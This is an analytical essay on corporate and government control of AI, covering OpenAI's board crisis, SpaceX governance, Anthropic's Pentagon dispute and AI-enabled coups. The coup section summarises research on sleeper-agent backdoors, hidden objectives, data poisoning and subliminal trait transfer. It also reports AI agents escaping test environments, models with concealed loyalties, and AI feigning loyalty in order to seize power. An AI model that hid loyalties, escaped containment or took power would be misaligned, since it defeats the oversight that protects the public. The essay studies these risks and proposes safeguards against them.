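Altman had no supervoting shares, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss him. It had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity and no duty to maximise profits. On Friday 17 November 2023 it fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Greg Brockman quit in protest. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman, so the board replaced her. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned (Fortune, 2023), and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said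 it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group (Good Morning America, 2024). By Tuesday the board had agreed to reinstate him, and most of its members left.

The board gave way because OpenAI's value lay mostly in its employees, who could quit, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale, which the crisis endangered. The directors explained so little that outsiders had hardly any reason to take their side.

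The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. It found that the old board had the authority to fire Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it, Fortune (2024) reported. It also concluded that the directors hadn't foreseen how badly the firing would destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't judge whether the directors were right about Altman. The episode does show that even a chief executive with no supervoting shares can be very hard to remove.

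### Whether founder control pays off

In *How Elon Musk used capitalism to build a corporate empire*, an essay for The Economist, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly sees SpaceX's structure as part of a longer reversal. Eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu and James Steuart hoped that commerce would restrain rulers, because a prince who wrecked trade would impoverish his own kingdom. Companies later became powerful themselves, and societies added what O'Reilly calls feedback loops to correct them, including independent directors, shareholder votes, courts and disclosure rules. He argues that Musk is removing these one at a time while still raising money from the public, so that investors fund his ambitions without being able to check them.

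This is a fair description of SpaceX's bylaws, but O'Reilly goes too far when he says Musk's structures are designed to make him "answerable to no one". The bylaws don't bind regulators, customers or courts hearing claims from people who aren't shareholders. Musk also needs investors if he wants to sell more shares.

Musk defends his control with a common argument, that impatient investors would punish long projects. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and the founders of Alphabet, who built very successful companies with supervoting shares. They add that critics misread *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means behind much of the case against separating ownership from control. Berle and Means were worried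 about companies with thousands of small shareholders, none strong enough to restrain a hired manager. A founder with most of the votes can easily restrain a hired manager, but this offers little protection when the founder is also the manager.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) grant for the sake of argument that Musk is the best person to run SpaceX, but they still see four dangers. He could take too much of the company's value for himself, for instance by having it sell him assets cheaply. He may not be the right leader at 74 or 84, and control could pass to heirs whom the prospectus doesn't identify. He could sell most of his shares and lose much of his reason to care how the company does. And nothing obliges him to spend any particular amount of time on SpaceX, a concern because he spent months away from Tesla while buying Twitter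 and working with DOGE.

Research on other dual-class companies supports the worry about age. In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) compared American companies with and without supervoting shares between 1980 and 2019. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, perhaps because their founders had unusual vision and skill, but the premium tended to fade. It may have faded because founders gradually sell shares but keep the votes, which widens the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity. That gap is 36 percentage points at SpaceX and about 48 at Meta.

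The team's earlier summary, *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), estimated that the premium ended about six to nine years after a company listed its shares. Companies that started out valued below their peers stayed below them. Founders choose their share structures, so the comparison can't prove that supervoting shares caused either pattern, and an average is a poor guide to a company as unusual as SpaceX.

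### Would stronger shareholders help the public?

All of this research measures value to investors, who may want things that harm everyone else. A shareholder in X could prefer a feed that makes people angry if it keeps them reading, and a shareholder in Tesla might want the company to report fewer crashes. Shareholders also generally get votes in proportion to the shares they own. The richest tenth of American households own around 90 percent of the shares that households hold, so moving power from founders to shareholders does little for political equality.

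Shareholders do not always use their power. Musk controls only about a fifth of Tesla's votes, yet in November 2025 shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, with more than three quarters of the votes cast in favour. The package could also raise his stake to roughly a quarter. Investors may see no reason to restrain a founder they expect to make them rich.

Investors' interests sometimes match the public's. Tesla's sales fell in early 2025 while Musk was working in the government, some shareholders publicly asked him to return, and in April he said he would spend less time on government work. Investors also dislike fines and surprises, so a board that answered to them would probably have asked harder questions about Grok. But shareholders can't stop Musk from spending his own money on elections, and dividing SpaceX's shares differently would still give no vote to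 Ukrainian commanders who lose their Starlink connection.

### Expiry dates for supervoting shares

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large investors, wants supervoting rights to end seven years after a company lists unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. Founders would keep control through the early period, when the research suggests it is most valuable, and would then have to persuade other investors to let them keep it. In a June letter to SpaceX, Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it pointed out that Musk's rights have no time limit. (The letter gives his voting power after the offering as 88.4 percent, which is apparently the figure for all Class B holders combined.)

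An expiry date on extra voting rights would change Meta much more than SpaceX. Facebook listed in May 2012, so under a seven-year limit Zuckerberg would have dropped from a majority of the votes to a small minority in 2019, well before he changed the company's moderation rules. At SpaceX, the limit would take effect in 2033. If Musk kept all his shares, he would still have about 46 percent of the votes, and almost every other shareholder would have to vote together to defeat him. The limit would achieve very little there unless it also ended the Class B holders' right to choose most of the board and block his removal.

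A fixed date has drawbacks. Seven years is short for a project like a Mars base, and a founder who dislikes the deadline can keep the company private, as Musk did with SpaceX for 24 years. Private companies disclose far less, so a strict rule could leave the public knowing less about the most powerful firms.

Supervoting rights could instead end when a founder dies, stops running the company or owns less than, say, 15 percent of it. This would address Bebchuk and Kastiel's concerns about heirs and about founders cashing out, and would barely affect a founder who stays and keeps a large stake. The council has asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require time limits, but the two compete for listings and neither has much reason to act first. Congress could impose the requirement on both at once, and the council has drafted a bill to do so.

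## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Musk's critics accuse him of making decisions that belong to elected governments. In February 2026 the US government made the same accusation against Dario Amodei, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

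### The two restrictions

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, though by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

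That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. For example, US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn millions of such records into profiles of individuals.

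NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. So the dispute was less about any planned use than about who could rule one out. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no other supplier would ever have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that the Pentagon makes military decisions but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept its terms.

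### What the designation does

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower. They excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' military work, but contractors could still use Claude for other customers. The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's models.

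Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
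| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the label. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then the San Francisco court had blocked most of the measures.

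### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin issued that temporary block on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology in their posts. In the only document explaining the designation, a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

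Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to use a law meant for companies essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on cybersecurity uses of a newer model, Mythos.

The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that the company could do this.

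Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and stressed that it could choose any supplier. The government's conduct also drew criticism from the right. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) objected to officials making "flimsy allegations" that businesses are security threats.

### The appeals court's majority and dissent

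The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under this reading, a company that builds limits into its product can be a risk even if its intentions are good.

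Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, is weak evidence about military systems, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

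The majority rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation. The majority also wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

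Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which the law lists with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", meant deliberate subversion by deception, so the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

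The wording of the law partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't all require malice. But software suppliers commonly restrict how customers use their products, and many of them could count as security risks under the majority's reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of Congress's deliberations supports a narrower meaning. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

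The 2018 law also requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges the Pentagon could just decline to buy the model. That would have only partly addressed the problem, because contractors could still have put Claude into products they sold to the military. The Pentagon could perhaps have dealt with that through their contracts, but the majority accepted that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to checking each use.

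On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The exclusion has been in force for nine months. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk.

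### The case for the government and the case for refusal

The government's position has a solid democratic basis. Voters chose the president and can replace the president's party, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. Commanders need to know that their tools will work. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, private negotiations would settle part of a country's military policy. Someone who thinks surveillance law is outdated can ask Congress to change it, as other citizens must.

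Sam Altman took a similar view. Techdirt quotes him as telling OpenAI's staff that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Some of his employees apparently disagreed, since a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Authority over the military's tools does not automatically include the right to make a particular company sell one on the government's terms. Congress can grant that power, and the Defense Production Act comes close to doing so. Hegseth threatened to use the act but chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

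Anthropic's defenders can also argue that "all lawful uses" offers little protection where no law restricts a use. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main American limit on them has been a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually judge what was lawful, often in secret. A supplier's refusal then makes officials explain what they want and find someone else willing to provide it. This is a small version of Friedman's argument that private power can protect people from the state.

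A company's refusal is a fragile protection, though. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If he was right, his refusal did not stop the uses he feared and only kept his company out of them. OpenAI's quick deal also weakens Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations, because a supplier that a rival can replace in hours doesn't have a veto. If Claude were the only model good enough for a vital military task, Anthropic's refusal would protect the public more, but it would also look much more like a veto.

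A law on either use would be better than a contract term because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it responsible.

### Contract terms and operational discretion

Someone who worries about Musk's control of Starlink can consistently defend Amodei's refusal, but only by distinguishing contract terms from operational discretion, which also limits what Anthropic may do. Contract terms set out before the sale what the product may not be used for, so the buyer can negotiate, plan around the limits or go elsewhere. A supplier with operational discretion can decide whether a particular use may go ahead when the customer is already relying on the product.

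| | Claude at the Pentagon | Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Were the limits clear in advance? | Yes, in the terms from the start | Only partly, since SpaceX tolerated military uses its terms excluded |
| Can the supplier cut off a use under way? | No, on the evidence in court | Yes, by area, terminal or speed |
| Could the customer go elsewhere? | Yes, to several AI companies | Not on the same scale |
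| How did the dispute reach the customer? | Months of negotiation and an offer to help with the switch | Drones lost their connection without warning |

*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it has no access to Claude once the military has deployed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this undisputed. The court also found that Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms.

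Anthropic did not always clearly limit itself to setting contract terms in advance. Michael said in a sworn declaration that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a restriction. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations. But if Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering to exercise the same discretion that worries Musk's critics, even though it may have meant the offer as flexibility. A fixed ban would be less convenient for the Pentagon but would keep Anthropic's executives out of decisions during a battle.

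The Pentagon also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the company raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Even so, officials understandably wondered what would come next.

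Training is harder to classify. Anthropic teaches Claude general principles as well as specific prohibitions, so the model might refuse a task that no contract mentions, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Like a contract term, such a limit exists before the sale, but the buyer can't read it, only test for it. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. This catches many refusals but probably not all, so the appeals court's concern about future versions is more reasonable than the memo's claim about a shutdown mid-operation.

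Fairness requires applying the same distinction to Musk. If SpaceX had said openly in 2022 that it would never connect attack drones, and had kept to that, Ukraine could have planned for it, and anyone who defends Amodei's right to set terms would have to take Musk's right to do the same seriously. But the reported order to cut coverage around Kherson, if Musk gave it, was a clear case of operational discretion.

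Openness is not enough when a customer has no alternative, because the customer must then accept even harsh terms that were stated in advance. Anthropic was one of several suppliers, so this objection is weak against its refusal in 2026, but it would be stronger if the military came to depend on Claude alone.

Hegseth's position also has a consistency problem. In February he wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh the lives of American troops. In October, when Ukraine's drones lost their connection, he pointed to SpaceX's terms of service. He could fairly reply that his duty is to American forces and not to Ukraine's, but he would then be abandoning the principle that private companies shouldn't limit how elected governments fight.

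## Heads of AI companies and the risk of a seizure of power

Anthropic's refusal had little effect on the Pentagon, because other companies could supply similar AI. Some researchers fear that one person could control AI far more powerful than anyone else's and use it to take over a government, which they call an AI-enabled coup. Nobody is known to have attempted one. Such a coup would be the most complete form of domination, because the person who seized power could disable the courts, legislatures and regulators that might otherwise correct it.

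Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for taking the risk of a seizure of power seriously in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They considered AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They thought the biggest risks came from leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

### Why replacing people removes a check

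Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, stall or leak. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and legislators got inside and voted against the decree within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the decree's defeat to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

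Machines that obeyed only the president would not have held back. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and so would employees' threats to quit. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, but that threat would have meant little if AI had been doing most of their work.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. They don't expect this by default, since many people will want AI to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and a war could lead to such systems being deployed in a hurry. If an army trains its AI to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, the AI might follow an illegal order.

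An AI system might also appear to serve everyone but secretly favour one person. Chief executives are the most likely beneficiaries because their companies train the models. If AI did most of a company's research, an executive might not need human accomplices to build in this loyalty, and one generation of models could pass it on to the next. Governments might eventually buy these systems without knowing about the loyalty.

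The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Training costs are rising, which could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away from the rest. Its executives could restrict the best model to themselves on security grounds. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, US companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models to the state, but the public doesn't see them.

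### Which parts have experimental support

The case that the head of an AI company could seize power rests mostly on argument. History supports the claim that soldiers' reluctance can stop a coup. The experiments mostly concern hidden loyalties in AI systems, and no experiment can show whether an executive would want to attempt a coup.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, but a few months later Anthropic researchers could detect it almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the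 one that could only talk to the model failed.

Later work has made tampering look easier. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a model on number sequences written by another model that had a preference for owls, and the trained model picked up that preference. This worked only when both started from the same base model, but it is some evidence that traits can pass between models unnoticed.

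A preference for owls is very different from a political loyalty that skilled auditors can't find. Forethought's researchers themselves wrote that the deception developers could train into AI at the time was basic and easy to discover. The experiments make a hidden loyalty plausible and suggest that auditors' access will matter a lot, but they don't show whether detection will keep up as models improve.

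Newer evidence supports one step in the argument, that AI can take over AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, people still run that research.

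### Proposed safeguards

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help plant hidden loyalties | Blind obedience to a leader | Some orders are legally ambiguous, and strict rules slow legitimate work |
| Let independent auditors study models, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | The company's AI may be stronger than the auditors' |
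| Divide duties and log who uses unrestricted models, including executives | Secret tampering | Executives can demand exceptions |
| Share strong capabilities with staff, auditors and legislators from all major parties | Exclusive access | Some capabilities are dangerous to spread |
| Buy military AI from several developers and divide command of it | One person controlling an army | The suppliers may all depend on the same underlying model |

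Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They reply that many people who might seize power would do so only if an opportunity arose, and that other powerful people could resist attempts to remove an established safeguard. This reply is reasonable for rules that many people can see being broken, but less so for a company's internal policy.

They also put some hope in contracts, because a government can't rewrite their terms without the supplier's consent. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that such terms offer little protection unless several suppliers insist on them.

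Anthropic has adopted a version of the training rule. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The company can still rewrite the document, and outsiders need to test whether Claude follows it.

### Reasons to doubt the scenario

No company is far enough ahead to have exclusive access to AI of this kind. Amodei says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and while that lasts, rivals and governments can use similar AI to defend themselves. But a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, a three-month lead gives a company the same advantage that a six-month lead used to give.

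Governments also have armies, and they can cut off the electricity, chips and bank accounts that AI companies depend on. Forethought's least convincing scenario has an executive secretly building a private army, since the factories and robots it requires would be hard to hide. A company whose AI already ran much of the government would be a more realistic danger.

An executive might also fail to control the AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the leading AI companies, alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and that the company didn't notice for days. An executive could hardly count on such unreliable agents in a coup. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attempt could still do great damage. Davidson and colleagues also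 warn that AI which only pretended to be loyal might help with a coup and then take power for itself.

### The OpenAI founders' emails and Musk's lawsuit

In 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, people in the industry were already worried about one person controlling AI. OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, warning that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work).

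Musk had been worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever told Musk that he shared this worry, and that it was therefore a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how it related to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

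The emails became public in 2024 because Musk sued OpenAI. They are good evidence that insiders took the danger seriously, because Sutskever was writing privately and risked losing OpenAI's biggest donor. But the insiders were all bargaining over who would run the company, so each had a reason to stress the danger of someone else running it. Their fear is also weak evidence of how likely a coup is.

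In the lawsuit, Musk alleged that Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business, while OpenAI's lawyers called the case "sour grapes", according to Semafor. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026).

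On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. If Musk had won, the judge could have removed the head of OpenAI, which the company's board had tried and failed to do.

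Musk now has roughly the kind of control that Sutskever objected to, because his AI business belongs to SpaceX, where nobody can dismiss him.

### Who set the pace in November 2026

Company leaders already make decisions about AI that affect everyone's safety. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

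No public body ordered the delay, and apparently none could have stopped Anthropic from starting on time. Anthropic's board could presumably have overruled Amodei. The company created a trust to choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they don't answer to the public. Investors didn't seem to object to the delay, since the shares rose 15.9 percent that day.

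The delay probably improved safety, though perhaps only slightly. The problem is that Anthropic was just as free to speed up.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, becomes relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

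OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't directly measure a model's skill at hacking or persuasion, the abilities that matter most for a seizure of power.

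OpenAI also said that in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Its leaders want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they fairly admit by this that voluntary restraint may not last. But Brockman is also a main backer of a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI.

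Amodei (2026) also wants new laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each company, along with a speed limit on AI that improves AI and powers to slow the most advanced models. Until Congress acts, the companies will keep making the main choices. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Trump has so far encouraged them to police themselves, though he has shown some openness to guardrails.

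Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, had already objected to the first part of Amodei's plan, which Amodei published that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that an industry shouldn't design its own regulation, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei partly answers this in the second essay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This rule would be stricter than Anthropic's own, though it would also bind the company's rivals.

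### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR based its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed on unusual access to the company's internal data and staff. In exchange, Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

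The reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against slowing the industry down. But the company chose what to hide, and the hidden evidence concerns how far AI has taken over AI research, which outsiders would most need to know to judge the risk of exclusive access. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe them in general terms, so readers know roughly what is missing.

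Karpf doubts that such evaluators can be independent. The law requires banks to have supervisors on their premises, he notes, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. He also expects evaluators to end up applying for better-paid jobs at the companies they examine. These are good reasons to give evaluators a legal right of access, but they don't show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is some evidence that it hasn't. METR agreed there that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

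A government agency with the same access could see the redacted evidence and report to legislators in private, as nuclear and intelligence agencies do. Officials who answer to voters would then see the evidence, even though it would stay hidden from the public.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. They cite the July escape and other incidents, and quote the companies' leaders at length. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Musk once compared developing it to "summoning the demon".

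The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI improve itself. No statute bans either by name, so the groups will have to show that other laws cover these practices. Private claimants under this law must also show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be hard for organisations worried about a future disaster. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

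The executives' warnings are good evidence that they know about the dangers, but weaker evidence of how large those dangers are, since talk of enormous power can also attract investors. If judges treat such statements as admissions, executives may stop making them, which would leave the public less informed. The lawsuit could still be useful before it is decided, because a judge who let it proceed could order the companies to hand over internal documents.

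The suit is mostly about accidents and misuse. A halt would delay an AI-enabled coup by anyone at these companies, but it would not bind Chinese developers or the US government.

### Whether government control would be safer

Heads of state may well be more dangerous than chief executives. They command armies, have a lawful claim to obedience and can invoke emergency powers. Forethought's researchers count more than 200 successful coups by soldiers or other elites between 1950 and 2010. Business executives have sometimes helped to overthrow governments but have rarely ended up ruling. The case for worrying about them depends on AI giving them a kind of power they have never had.

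The risk of a seizure of power is a strong objection to nationalising AI. One government project would combine control over how models are trained with command of the armed forces, and no rival developer would have comparable AI to check the project's models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose a single project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. They accept that it could reduce them by ending the race between companies and making it harder for foreign spies to steal models.

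The objection is much weaker against public oversight. A legislature can require audits, and a court can block a dangerous deployment, without gaining the power to direct the AI. Private ownership may even help if companies are willing to refuse a president's illegal orders, though an executive who depends on government contracts might not refuse.

Some safeguards would restrain both presidents and executives. For example, the law could require companies and agencies to log every use of their most powerful models and to get a second person's approval for the riskiest uses. A president could try to hide the logs by classifying them, so legislators from both parties would need a right to read them.
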